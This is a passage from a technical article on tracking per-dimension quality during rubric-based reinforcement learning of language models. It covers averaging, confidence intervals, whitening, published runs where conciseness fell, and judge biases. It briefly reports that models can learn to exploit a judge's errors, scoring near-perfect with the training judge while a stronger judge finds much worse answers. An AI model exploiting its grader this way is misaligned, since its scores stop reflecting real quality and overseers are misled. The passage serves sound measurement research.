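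The evaluation rubrics must also stay fixed when the training rubrics change. The refinement process in *Rubricon* makes rubrics 19–82% larger and shifts their composition towards reasoning. If researchers refined the evaluation rubrics this way partway through a run, the later scores would measure something different from the earlier ones.

### Averaging and confidence intervals

Let $\bar r_d(x,t)$ be the model's average score on dimension $d$ for prompt $x$ at checkpoint $t$, and let $Q_d$ be the set of prompts with at least one criterion in that dimension. The plotted score is

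$$S_d(t)=\frac{1}{|Q_d|}\sum_{x\in Q_d}\bar r_d(x,t)$$

Averaging scores within each prompt before averaging across prompts keeps long rubrics from dominating. Suppose one prompt has eight completeness criteria, all of which the model meets, and another has two, neither of which it meets. Pooling the ten verdicts gives a completeness score of 80%, but averaging by prompt gives 50%.

Each dimension's average excludes prompts that have no criteria in that dimension, so different curves can average over different numbers of prompts. A dimension that few prompts cover has a wider confidence interval.

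One way to calculate the interval is a paired bootstrap. A program draws 128 prompts at random with replacement from an evaluation set of 128, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the change on each dimension for that draw, then repeats the whole process several thousand times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Each prompt's scores before and after training stay together, which cancels out differences in difficulty between prompts. The program draws whole prompts instead of single criteria because the verdicts on one response are related.

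For example, suppose the average score on a dimension falls by 0.06, and the changes on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 128 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to −0.01, so the decline is probably real. If only 40 prompts cover the dimension, the interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.03, so the data are also consistent with a small improvement.

Comparing many scores with those of the starting model makes false alarms more likely. Six dimensions at 26 later checkpoints give 156 comparisons. Even if nothing had changed, about eight of the 95% intervals for the differences would exclude zero on average. Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding before the run which checkpoint and dimensions they will test.

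Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared two strengths of training guidance on 900 questions. The stronger guidance scored 0.011 higher on the targeted capability, but the paired bootstrap interval runs from −0.004 to 0.026, so the extra strength may have made no difference. They give no intervals for their capability scores on the 128 questions, so small differences between methods are hard to interpret.

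A bootstrap over prompts also can't show how much the result would vary across repeated training runs. Measuring that requires training several times with different random seeds. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses three seeds for each method in its main comparison. One of its win rates averages 65.7% over the three seeds, with a spread of ±13.2 points, so a single run could have given a quite different win rate.

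### Response length

A longer response has more chances to meet a criterion, so a rise in completeness means less if responses have also become much longer. In Xia, Xu and Shi's chat run with the ordinary rubric reward, average response length on Arena-Hard v2.0, a chat benchmark, rose from 3,744 at step 400 to 5,180 at step 600. Length dipped at step 500, so measurements at only two checkpoints could have overstated or understated the trend.

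Response length alone isn't enough to tell whether responses got worse. Some questions need longer answers, and when quality falls, the extra length may not be the cause. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical responses became four times as long and scored worse on criteria written by physicians, but cutting the length by 42% didn't restore those scores.

Logging how many responses reach the maximum length is also useful. Sampling stops at that length, which can cut off a response's final advice and lower its completeness score.

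### Measures of balance

Several summary measures can help to describe how even the gains are, though none is an established standard. Here is an invented run in which completeness carries 60% of the weight:

| | Completeness (60%) | Accuracy (20%) | Conciseness (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.698 |
| Gain | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.06 | +0.178 |
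| Gain divided by headroom | +50% | +25% | −15% | +37% |
| Gain times weight | +0.180 | +0.010 | −0.012 | +0.178 |
| Share of total gain | 101% | 6% | −7% | 100% |

The total rises from 0.52 to about 0.70 while conciseness falls. The simplest summary is a list of the changes in each dimension's score, here +0.30, +0.05 and −0.06. With three to six dimensions, there is little reason to compress this list. The other measures are best read alongside it.

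Completeness gained six times as many points as accuracy, but only twice as much relative to headroom, the gap between the starting score and the maximum. A decline is clearer as a share of the starting score; conciseness, for example, lost a tenth of its starting score. Measuring against headroom also makes small changes near the maximum look large. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is 50% of the headroom, but may come from a few verdicts.

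The change in the worst dimension is −0.06, because conciseness fell by that amount and no other dimension did worse. The lowest score still rose by 0.14, from 0.40 for completeness at the start to 0.54 for conciseness at the end.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues report both kinds of measure, along with averages over the whole run. One method they tested, RuscaRL, gives the model hints from the rubric while it writes and gradually withdraws them. On the capability that was weakest at the start, RuscaRL averaged 56.08 out of 100 over the run, compared with 55.02 for a simpler baseline. But its lowest capability score at the end was 45.20, compared with 47.06 for the baseline, and it lost 2.31 points on one of the initially strong capabilities, while the baseline lost 0.45. Whether RuscaRL looks better than the baseline therefore depends on the measure, although without confidence intervals some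 of these differences may be noise.

Any measure based on the worst dimension is biased downwards, because the dimension that looks worst tends to be one with a large negative sampling error. If six dimensions don't change and their measured changes have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.027, the worst of the six will show a decline of about 0.03 on average. Repeating the whole calculation on the two sets of samples from the starting model gives a fairer baseline than zero.

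Each dimension's share of the total gain shows how much of the rise came from it. In the table, completeness has a share slightly over 100% because the loss on conciseness cancels part of its gain. A heavier weight raises a dimension's share, so a large share for completeness partly reflects the weight the rubric's author chose. Shares become unstable when the total hardly changes. If one dimension contributes +0.05 and another −0.04, the total rises by only 0.01, and their shares are 500% and −400%.

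The calculation in the table works because the weights are the same for every prompt. In real datasets they differ, and multiplying a dimension's average gain by its average weight can give the wrong contribution. Suppose conciseness has half the weight on one prompt, where it gains 0.2, and a tenth of the weight on another, where it gains nothing. The average gain is 0.1 and the average weight is 0.3, which gives 0.03. The true contribution is 0.05, the average of 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2) on the first prompt and 0 on the second. The program therefore has to multiply the gain by the weight on each prompt before averaging, and count prompts that don't cover the dimension as zero.

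### Cholesky whitening

A generally good response tends to score well on several dimensions, so a dimension's curve can rise or stay flat because responses improved in general, even while the quality specific to that dimension declined. Xia, Xu and Shi separate general from dimension-specific changes using Cholesky whitening, which takes the dimensions in a chosen order and removes from each one whatever the earlier ones predict.

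The first step is to standardize the scores, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For two standardized dimensions $z_1$ and $z_2$ with correlation $\rho$, the whitened scores are

$$u_1=z_1,\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-\rho z_1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The first dimension is unchanged. For the second, $\rho z_1$ is the value that a linear regression on the first would predict, and the numerator is the actual score minus this prediction. Dividing by the denominator rescales the result to a standard deviation of 1. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026), a paper on statistical testing, describes a whitened score as the number of conditional standard deviations by which a variable differs from its predicted value.

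Suppose the correlation is 0.8, and during training the first dimension rises by 0.5 standard deviations and the second by 0.1. Given the correlation, a rise of 0.5 on the first predicts a rise of 0.4 on the second. The whitened score of the second changes by

$$\frac{0.1-0.8\times0.5}{\sqrt{1-0.8^2}}=\frac{0.1-0.4}{0.6}=-0.5$$

So the second dimension's raw score rose, but its whitened score fell.

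With more than two dimensions, the method regresses each one on all the earlier ones. In matrix form, it factors the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the scores as $LL^\top$, where $L$ has zeros above its diagonal, and computes the whitened scores as $L^{-1}z$. The method is named after this factorization.

Plotting scores over training also requires a fixed reference. The means, standard deviations and correlations should come from one set of responses, such as the starting model's, and stay the same for every checkpoint. Standardizing each checkpoint separately would set every average to zero and erase the trend.

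### Why the order matters

If the second dimension in the example is put first, it keeps its rise of 0.1, and the other dimension's whitened change becomes (0.5 − 0.08) / 0.6 = 0.7. Both dimensions now rise, although the scores are the same as before.

Pournaderi gives a more extreme example, with a correlation of 0.9 and a single observation whose standardized values are 2 and 0. When the first variable is processed first, the whitened values are 2.00 and −4.13. When the second is processed first, it stays at 0 and the first becomes +4.59. Both results reflect the same unusual gap between two variables that usually move together, but it appears as a low second value in one order and a high first value in the other.

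The order is easy to get wrong because there are two conventions. Xia, Xu and Shi cite *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) for the method, but that paper factors the inverse of the covariance matrix. Nouraie and Muller (2026) point out in *Decorrelation Before Variable Selection* that this amounts to reversing the order, so the last dimension stays intact instead of the first, as in Xia, Xu and Shi's formula. Someone who takes the formula from Kessy and colleagues could therefore get a curve with the opposite sign.

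When a dimension comes last, whitening removes whatever can be predicted from all the others, regardless of their order. With five dimensions, five of the 120 possible orders are therefore enough: placing each dimension last in turn gives one curve per dimension without an arbitrary choice of order. In the example, these curves change by +0.7 for the first dimension and −0.5 for the second.

Another option is a whitening method that doesn't depend on the order of the dimensions. Kessy and colleagues show that there are infinitely many ways to whiten a set of variables, and recommend ZCA-cor for keeping each whitened variable as close as possible to the original. In the example, ZCA-cor gives +0.67 and −0.22, so the second dimension still declines, but less than half as much. However, each whitened score is now a mixture of all the dimensions, which makes it harder to describe than a score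 that measures what the others don't predict.

### What a whitened decline proves

A decline in a whitened score means that the dimension's raw score rose less than the other scores predicted. Responses may still have improved on that dimension, as they did slightly in the example. Nouraie and Muller warn more generally that this kind of transformation changes what the variables mean, so a whitened curve labelled "conciseness" is no longer a score for conciseness.

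The prediction may be a poor guide to training. The correlation comes from differences between responses, which may arise because some prompts are easier than others on every dimension. A correlation of that kind gives no reason to expect that training on one dimension will raise another by the same proportion. A dimension with little room to improve also can't gain as much as one with a lot, so its whitened score may fall even if the model gets no worse on it.

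The size of the decline is sensitive to the estimated correlation. For the same changes in the raw scores, the decline is 0.35 at a correlation of 0.7 and 0.80 at a correlation of 0.9, and it disappears at 0.2. Missing dimensions add to the uncertainty. If a prompt has no accuracy criteria, whitening can't remove the influence of accuracy from its other scores, so an average over prompts mixes scores that have had this influence removed with scores that haven't.

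A falling whitened score can still show where to look for a loss. Xia, Xu and Shi examined the training samples, and then the conciseness criteria, after the whitened score for communication style fell. The raw score on those criteria also fell, which is much stronger evidence of a loss than the whitened curve because it doesn't depend on a correlation or on the order of the dimensions.

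## Do the dimensions rise together in published training runs?

Most dimensions usually rise together, but often not all of them do. In the few runs with published scores for separate qualities, the total rose while at least one quality stalled or got worse. Breakdowns by difficulty, topic or benchmark look more even, and in several of them every score improved.

Many papers lead with overall scores. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, emphasize overall gains on HealthBench and on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Such gains could come from broad improvement or from a large improvement in a few qualities.

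### A chat run in which conciseness fell

The clearest published case of a quality falling during training is the chat run by Xia, Xu and Shi. They trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps on the ordinary weighted total, with GPT-4.1 mini as the training judge. Their 6,400 prompts came from a dataset of about 110,000 prompts with machine-written rubrics, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *RubricHub*. Each step used 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt, so the run covered the set three times.

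The total score kept rising, but communication style stagnated because a steady decline on its conciseness criteria (33.37% of its weight) offset gains on its other criteria. The whitened score for factual reliability also fell, but that alone is weak evidence that factual reliability got worse.

On Arena-Hard v2.0, the model scored 61.75 before training, 70.79 at its best checkpoint and 67.41 on average over steps 400 to 600. Late in training it had lost part of its gain but was still clearly better than at the start. Some of the apparent loss comes from comparing an average with the highest of many scores, which is usually high partly by chance.

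Xia, Xu and Shi also sorted the criteria for science and medical prompts into dimensions. The weights were uneven in all three domains, but least so in medicine. If uneven weights cause the late decline, the medical run should keep more of its gain than the other two. These are the results with the ordinary total:

| Training prompts | Benchmark | Before | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 400–600 | Share of best gain lost |
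|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Arena-Hard v2.0 | 61.75 | 70.79 | 67.41 | 37% |
| Science | ResearchQA | 60.65 | 79.97 | 79.56 | 2% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 36.36 | 43.94 | 40.71 | 43% |
| Medicine | HealthBench | 34.59 | 55.21 | 53.76 | 7% |

Chat and medicine fit the prediction, but science fits it on only one benchmark. Training on the same science prompts kept nearly all of the gain on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions with rubrics, but lost almost half of the gain on GPQA Diamond. ResearchQA is much closer to the training task, so the similarity between a benchmark and the training data may matter as much as the balance of the weights. Dimension curves would be a more direct test, but Xia, Xu and Shi plot them only for chat, not for science or medicine.

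### Hard criteria gained most and still scored lowest

*Focal Reward* divides criteria by difficulty instead of by quality. In the fixed-weight runs of Huang, Zhao and colleagues, a larger Qwen3 model was the judge, and each run lasted 500 steps on 10,000 general or 10,000 science prompts. The table gives the average scores before and after training, for criteria on which the untrained model scored below 5 out of 10 (hard), above 8.5 (easy) or in between (medium):

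| Model and prompts | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 3.24 → 5.24 | 7.65 → 7.92 | 9.37 → 9.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 2.87 → 4.82 | 7.67 → 7.99 | 9.31 → 9.45 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general | 2.74 → 4.27 | 7.69 → 7.98 | 9.32 → 9.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 3.68 → 6.22 | 7.59 → 8.11 | 9.34 → 9.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 2.58 → 4.92 | 7.69 → 8.11 | 9.25 → 9.39 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, science | 2.47 → 4.85 | 7.76 → 7.89 | 9.28 → 9.42 |

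All three groups improved in all six runs. Hard criteria still scored lowest at the end, but the gap between them and easy criteria shrank in every run, from 6.13 to 4.27 points in the first row. These runs therefore support the claim that scores are uneven much better than the claim that training neglects weak criteria.

The remaining gap can still be serious for a user. After training, only 29% to 42% of responses scored above the threshold on hard criteria, compared with 88% to 89% on easy ones. In one example from Huang, Zhao and colleagues, a user asked the model to pretend to be Tong Chi Ming, a man living in the UK. The model trained with fixed weights instead wrote a profile of him in the third person. The profile scored 2.0 on the requirement to speak as him, even though that requirement carried 37.5% of the weight, and between 7.8 and 9.0 on the other five criteria. The researchers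 selected this example, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

Part of the gain on hard criteria is probably regression to the mean. Criteria that landed in the hard group because of an unluckily low first score would tend to score higher on a second test even if the model hadn't changed. The effect can be large. Some criteria in these rubrics are strict rules that earn either 0 or 10. Suppose the untrained model satisfies each of a set of such rules 60% of the time, so their true average is 6, and each rule's first score is an average over eight responses. By chance, about 17% of the rules will score below 5 and land in the hard group, where they will average 3.3. If the same model writes eight new responses, these rules will average about 6 again. That apparent gain of 2.7 points, without any training, is larger than any gain in the table.

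The real effect is probably smaller, because the model fails some hard criteria almost every time, so bad luck doesn't explain its low scores on them. But the hard group seems to be small and extreme, and regression to the mean is strongest in such groups. In the first run in the table, the average over all criteria rose by only 0.27 points, from 8.21 to 8.48. If this is a plain average, and every other criterion gained at least the 0.14 points that easy criteria did, hard criteria made up at most about 7% of the total.

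For easy criteria, the bias is in the opposite direction. That group includes some criteria on which the untrained model was lucky, and it would tend to score lower on these in a second test. The gain of 0.14 points therefore probably understates how much the model improved on easy criteria.

Researchers can avoid the bias by using one set of responses from the untrained model to choose the groups and a second set to measure the starting scores. Comparing two trained models on the same groups also avoids most of it. Training with adaptive reward weights led to scores 0.3 to 0.5 points higher on hard criteria than training with fixed weights, so training can affect scores on these criteria.

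However, difficulty groups can't replace dimensions. A hard criterion may concern accuracy, format or tone, so the average of every difficulty group could rise while conciseness gets worse. This is realistic here because the responses in these runs became several times longer.

### Runs in which every benchmark improved

The same fixed-weight models also did better on every benchmark that Huang, Zhao and colleagues tried. They tested the models trained on general prompts on instruction following, difficult chat requests, writing and emotional intelligence. With equal weights on all criteria, Qwen2.5-7B improved as follows:

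- AlpacaEval 2.0 (instruction following): 24.50 to 41.22
- Arena-Hard (difficult chat requests): 39.91 to 48.06
- WritingBench: 47.16 to 53.52
- EQ-Bench 3 (emotional intelligence): 35.31 to 41.78

The models trained on science prompts improved on both GPQA Diamond and HealthBench. Across three models, six benchmarks and two ways of setting the fixed weights, all 36 scores were higher than before training. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for response length, so the longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the gain there.

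Li and colleagues found a similarly even pattern on nine benchmarks. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B on 30,000 responses with high rubric scores, then applied reinforcement learning with the ordinary weighted total as the reward. Reinforcement learning raised all nine scores for both models. The smallest gains were on a creative writing test (3.5 points for the 14B model and 4.3 for the 4B model), and the largest were on Arena-Hard v2.0 (39.5 and 43.3 points, respectively).

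These gains are more informative than the paper's larger gains over the original base models. Qwen3-4B-Base scored only 0.1 on Arena-Hard, so almost any training in how to answer requests would have raised its score. The fine-tuned models could already follow instructions, but reinforcement learning still improved every score.

But Li and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning separately for medicine, instruction following, writing, science and chat, so the nine scores for each model size appear to come from five separately trained versions. The results show that the method works in each domain, but not that one model can improve in all of them at once. Separate training avoids the conflict that Huang, Zhuang and colleagues called the "seesaw effect", which they saw when they trained one model on creative work and strict instructions together.

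The runs in this group are good evidence against the idea that rubric training generally improves one ability by damaging the rest. But they are much weaker evidence about whether accuracy, completeness and conciseness improve together within a single answer, because a benchmark score is also a total.

### The same medical runs by topic and by quality

In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) published both kinds of breakdown for the same models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on medical dialogues and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult HealthBench cases. Their reward adds points for the criteria a response meets and subtracts points for faults. They don't divide the total by the maximum possible score, but this doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

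HealthBench sorts conversations into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and global health. It also sorts individual criteria into five qualities, which it calls axes. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes them roughly as follows:

- Accuracy covers correct facts and appropriate expressions of uncertainty.
- Completeness asks whether the response includes all the essential information.
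- Communication quality asks whether the response is clear, well structured and pitched at the right technical level.
- Context awareness covers the user's role, location and earlier messages, and whether the model asks for missing information.
- Instruction following covers specific requests, such as a particular format.

All seven themes improved. With the largest training set, the score for emergency referrals rose from 9.3 to 51.6, for global health from 7.1 to 41.9, and for response depth, the theme with the smallest gain, from 5.1 to 13.4. The axes tell a different story:

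| Axis | Before | About 2,000 dialogues | About 8,000 dialogues | About 28,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 42.0 | 48.9 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 42.1 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 16.8 | 32.3 | 31.3 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 50.5 | 49.1 |
| Total | 7.0 | 27.5 | 33.6 | 37.3 |

With 28,000 dialogues, four axes rose, but communication quality fell by 15.4 points, more than a quarter of its starting score. The score for the "communication" theme rose from 8.6 to 30.9. A theme score counts every criterion for the conversations on that topic, including those about accuracy and completeness, so large gains on those can outweigh a loss in clarity. A breakdown by topic is therefore a poor test of whether qualities improve together, even when a topic shares its name with a quality.

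Several models in the paper score exactly 0 on various themes and axes. Because HealthBench subtracts points for faults, these may be negative scores reported as 0. If so, some starting scores were lower than the table shows, and the gain on context awareness was larger.

The training data may have contributed to the fall in communication quality. Before training, Wang and colleagues removed criteria that the model already met in most of its responses. Communication quality was the model's strongest axis, so the filter probably removed many communication criteria. The reward would then have done little to stop the model from getting worse at meeting them. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation in their main results, but it would be easy to check by training once with the filter and once without.

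Comparison with other models suggests that the loss was partly avoidable. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model that also learned from rubrics, scored 44.6 on completeness, 4.3 points below the 28,000-dialogue model, and 51.6 on communication quality, 9.5 points above it. But Baichuan-M2-32B is about eight times as large, and writing answers that are both complete and clear may be harder for a small model.

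Rubric-free comparisons point to a wider set of losses. Mahmoud and colleagues found that completeness stayed above parity, while factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety fell below it in every run. Completeness also came out ahead in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, but accuracy rose there too.

### What a stronger judge found at the end of training

*Rubric Dropout* adds a breakdown by a reference judge. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science prompts from RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to new prompts. The following percentages of criteria passed at step 600 with the ordinary reward:

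| Type of criterion | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: all clinical content | 50.2 | 44.5 |
| Medical: context awareness | 31.3 | 34.0 |
| Medical: communication | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| Science: comparison | 41.9 | 35.5 |
| Science: limitations | 52.4 | 51.0 |
| Science: impact | 48.9 | 41.2 |
| Science: examples | 59.5 | 47.9 |
| Science: citations | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Science: other | 50.9 | 41.1 |

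The clinical row includes context awareness along with accuracy and completeness. The scores are clearly uneven, but without starting values the table can't show which types of criteria improved and which got worse. Communication criteria, for example, may have started at 20% or at 50%.

In the 8B science run, the reference judge's overall score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, so scores on at least some criteria must have dropped sharply. Yang and colleagues conclude that criteria asking for substantial content decline first. They base this on a comparison with a second run, in which the reward ignored a random half of each rubric at every step. The two runs had similar peaks, but by step 600 the second was ahead by 14.0 points on comparison criteria, 12.4 on limitations, 9.1 on impact and only 3.9 on examples.

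That makes it plausible that the ordinary run lost most on analysis. But a comparison at the end of training can't show which criteria declined first, and the pattern doesn't appear in the smaller model. With the same change to the reward, Qwen3-4B scored 1.0 point lower on comparison, 0.5 lower on limitations and 2.5 higher on impact. Response length may also partly explain the collapse in the 8B run. Late in training, every science response from the ordinary run reached the maximum length, so the limit may have cut off analysis that would have come near the end.

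The medical run shows that such losses may barely appear in the training judge's scores. Over steps 400 to 600, the 8B model's average reward on the training prompts was 98.0%. A dimension that carried a fifth of the weight in every rubric must therefore have scored at least 90%, even if it accounted for all the missing reward. By the training judge's scores, every substantial dimension was close to its maximum, and the dimensions looked well balanced. On new medical prompts, however, the reference judge marked half of the clinical criteria and about a third of the communication criteria as met. The prompts and rubrics also differed, so the change of judge doesn't explain the whole gap.

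### Mostly Qwen models and single runs

All the training runs with these breakdowns used Qwen models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Models from other families may start with different strengths and tendencies, and much larger models may be better at writing answers that are both complete and concise. The runs also cover only a few kinds of prompt, mainly chat, science and medicine.

Repeated runs are rare. *MetaRubric* (2026), a paper on adapting rubrics during training, reports using only one random seed for each configuration, but Lan used five seeds for each of four Qwen3 models. When these models were trained on the ordinary weighted total, their average HealthBench scores ranged from 0.556 for the 1.7B model to 0.762 for the 14B model. Lan's main comparison gives only total scores, although Lan had already sorted the criteria into the five HealthBench axes.

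Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts twice with the same modified reward. Over steps 400 to 600, the two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1% under the reference judge, compared with 23.2% for the run with the ordinary reward. One repetition therefore suggests a clear benefit from the modification, and the other suggests none.

Differences of three points between single runs are therefore weak evidence, and that includes the late decline on Arena-Hard in the chat run by Xia, Xu and Shi. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, communication quality fell by between 10.8 and 15.4 points with all three training sets, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, the sets shared some sources and the runs used the same method.

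## What can make the curves for separate dimensions misleading?

A conciseness curve plots the average of a judge's verdicts. It can fall because responses have become wordier, or because the prompts, the rubric, the judge or the grouping of criteria has changed. It can also stay flat while conciseness gets worse.

### Judges confuse one quality with another

A judge that finds a response impressive in one respect may also mark it up in others. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since the 1920s. It makes dimensions seem to move together more than they do. Suppose completeness rises by 0.20 and conciseness falls by 0.05, but the halo effect adds 30% of the change in completeness to the conciseness scores. The conciseness curve then shows a gain of 0.01 (−0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20) instead of a loss.

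Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested LLM judges on texts damaged in one respect at a time. GPT-4 altered 1,000 short texts in 18 ways, such as misspelling words, deleting a sentence or changing a fact. GPT-3.5 then scored the originals and the altered versions on 11 criteria. When a text contradicted its source, the score for non-contradiction fell by 3.68 points, as it should. The scores for fluency and grammar also fell, by 2.80 and 2.78 points, even though the changed facts had nothing to do with grammar. Deleting a sentence lowered the score for informativeness by only 0.11.

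GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing damage, but worse at ignoring damage that was irrelevant to the criterion. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion led to slight, unstable improvements.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the halo effect too, and its size depends partly on how many criteria they grade at once. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score essays written for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies. The study measures halo as the correlation between a judge's sub-scores that remains after adjusting statistically for the essay's overall quality and the judge's strictness. For six cheaper judges, the median correlation was 0.31 when they scored all competencies in one call and 0.16 when they scored each in a separate call. On two sets of English essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone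 of two trained human raters. Sunkavalli added both tests after registering the study plan and regards the comparison with humans as unresolved.

Grading criteria together instead of separately also changes some yes/no verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods on HealthBench. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, 88.7% of the verdicts agreed, but the whole set of verdicts matched for only 36% of the conversations. Chance explains little of the disagreement, because repeated gradings agreed at least 98% of the time. Full matches can be uncommon even when most individual verdicts agree. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 11.3% chance of changing, about 30% of the sets would match in full.

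A changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave three language models 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, all with human labels:

| Judge | Verdicts changed by joint grading | Verdicts changed by repeating joint grading | Accuracy, joint minus separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 points |
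| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 points |

Joint grading changed more verdicts than a rerun did, but didn't lower overall accuracy. (The reruns covered only a tenth of the texts, and the joint and separate gradings took place eight days apart.) The gains in accuracy came mainly from one set of learner essays. Without that set, the differences were −0.5, −0.7 and +1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

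A judge can show a halo effect even if it is equally accurate when grading dimensions jointly and separately. It can make the same number of mistakes either way, but concentrate them in the same responses when it grades jointly. This would barely affect the average score, but it would distort a comparison between dimensions.

Xia and colleagues graded all the criteria for a prompt in one call. Any halo effect would pull the scores for different dimensions together, so it is more likely to have hidden part of the decline in conciseness in their chat run than to have caused it.

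To check for this, researchers can regrade a few hundred stored responses from the start and end of training, with one call per criterion. If the conciseness score falls only under separate grading, joint grading was probably hiding the loss. Separate calls don't fully solve the problem, because GPT-3.5 confused criteria even when it scored them one at a time. Researchers can therefore repeat the test by Hu and colleagues on their own data, for example by inserting a false fact into some responses and seeing which other scores change.

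### The judge is more accurate on some dimensions than on others

Let $q$ be the share of responses that truly meet a criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of these that it marks as met, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the others that it wrongly marks as met. The score on the curve is then

$$\text{observed pass rate}=q\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-q)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

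If the two rates stay constant, a real change of $\Delta q$ appears as $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\Delta q$. Here are two dimensions on which the true pass rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50:

| TPR | FPR | Observed start | Observed end | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

The dimension with the lenient judge seems stronger throughout and seems to improve less, although the model did equally well on both.

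Errors of this size are realistic. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger ones. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked criteria as met in 10.3% of all verdicts and as unmet in 6.8%. In science, the shares were 19.8% and 4.4%. To use these shares in the formula, we have to convert them to a TPR and an FPR. If half of the criteria were truly met, GPT-4o-mini would have a TPR of 0.86 and an FPR of 0.21 in medicine, and 0.91 and 0.40 in science. A real gain of 0.20 would then appear as 0.13 in medicine and 0.10 in science. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly marked criteria as met in 37.1% of medical verdicts, so under the same assumption it would show that gain as 0.05.

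Those figures compare subjects, but the kinds of mistake suggest that the false positive rate also differs between dimensions. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In about a third of cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted a response that had only one. A dimension with many such criteria would have a higher false positive rate than one with simple requirements, and completeness may well be such a dimension.

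*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had three judges score the same outputs on several qualities. The judges disagreed more on noise sensitivity (errors caused by distracting material) than on faithfulness, with average standard deviations of 0.221 and 0.100 respectively. Rerunning a single judge produced a standard deviation of only about 0.05 on either quality, so most of the disagreement was systematic. If the two scales are comparable, at least one judge must have been considerably less accurate on noise sensitivity than on faithfulness, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

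*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes reporting false-accept and false-reject rates for each line of a checklist. Measuring these rates requires trusted labels, usually from people. Researchers can then undo the compression by dividing the observed gain by TPR − FPR. In the second row of the table, 0.12 / 0.60 gives the true gain of 0.20.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the labels. An FPR of 0.35 estimated from 100 responses that fail the criterion has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the corrected gain could be between 0.17 and 0.24 even if everything else were known exactly. The labelled sample also has to include responses from late in training, because the judge's errors can increase when the model learns to exploit them.

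### The mix of prompts changes

Suppose a model improves on both easy and hard prompts, while the training software gradually moves towards hard ones:

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Share of easy prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.72 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.35 | 40% | 0.58 |

The average falls by 0.14 even though the model improved on both groups. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can arise from a deliberate curriculum or from software that skips prompts on which every response earns the same reward. As the model masters the easy prompts, the software skips more of them.

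Curves for single dimensions are especially sensitive to which prompts are in each training step, because each dimension appears in only some rubrics. If a step has 32 prompts and a quarter of them have criteria on safety, the step's safety score is an average over eight prompts, and a few unusually hard ones can lower it a lot.

A fixed evaluation set removes the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the same 300 prompts in each subject every 25 updates. If only the training logs exist, researchers can weight the late scores by the early mix of prompts, which gives 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.75, a small gain over 0.72.

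Comparing results by difficulty works only if the definition of an easy prompt stays the same. Yazdani and colleagues sorted criteria into difficulty bands by the untrained model's results, then compared trained models within each band. If the bands instead followed the current model's scores, prompts would move from "hard" to "easy" as the model improved, and the mix of prompts in each band would change again.

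### Scores near the maximum hide further change

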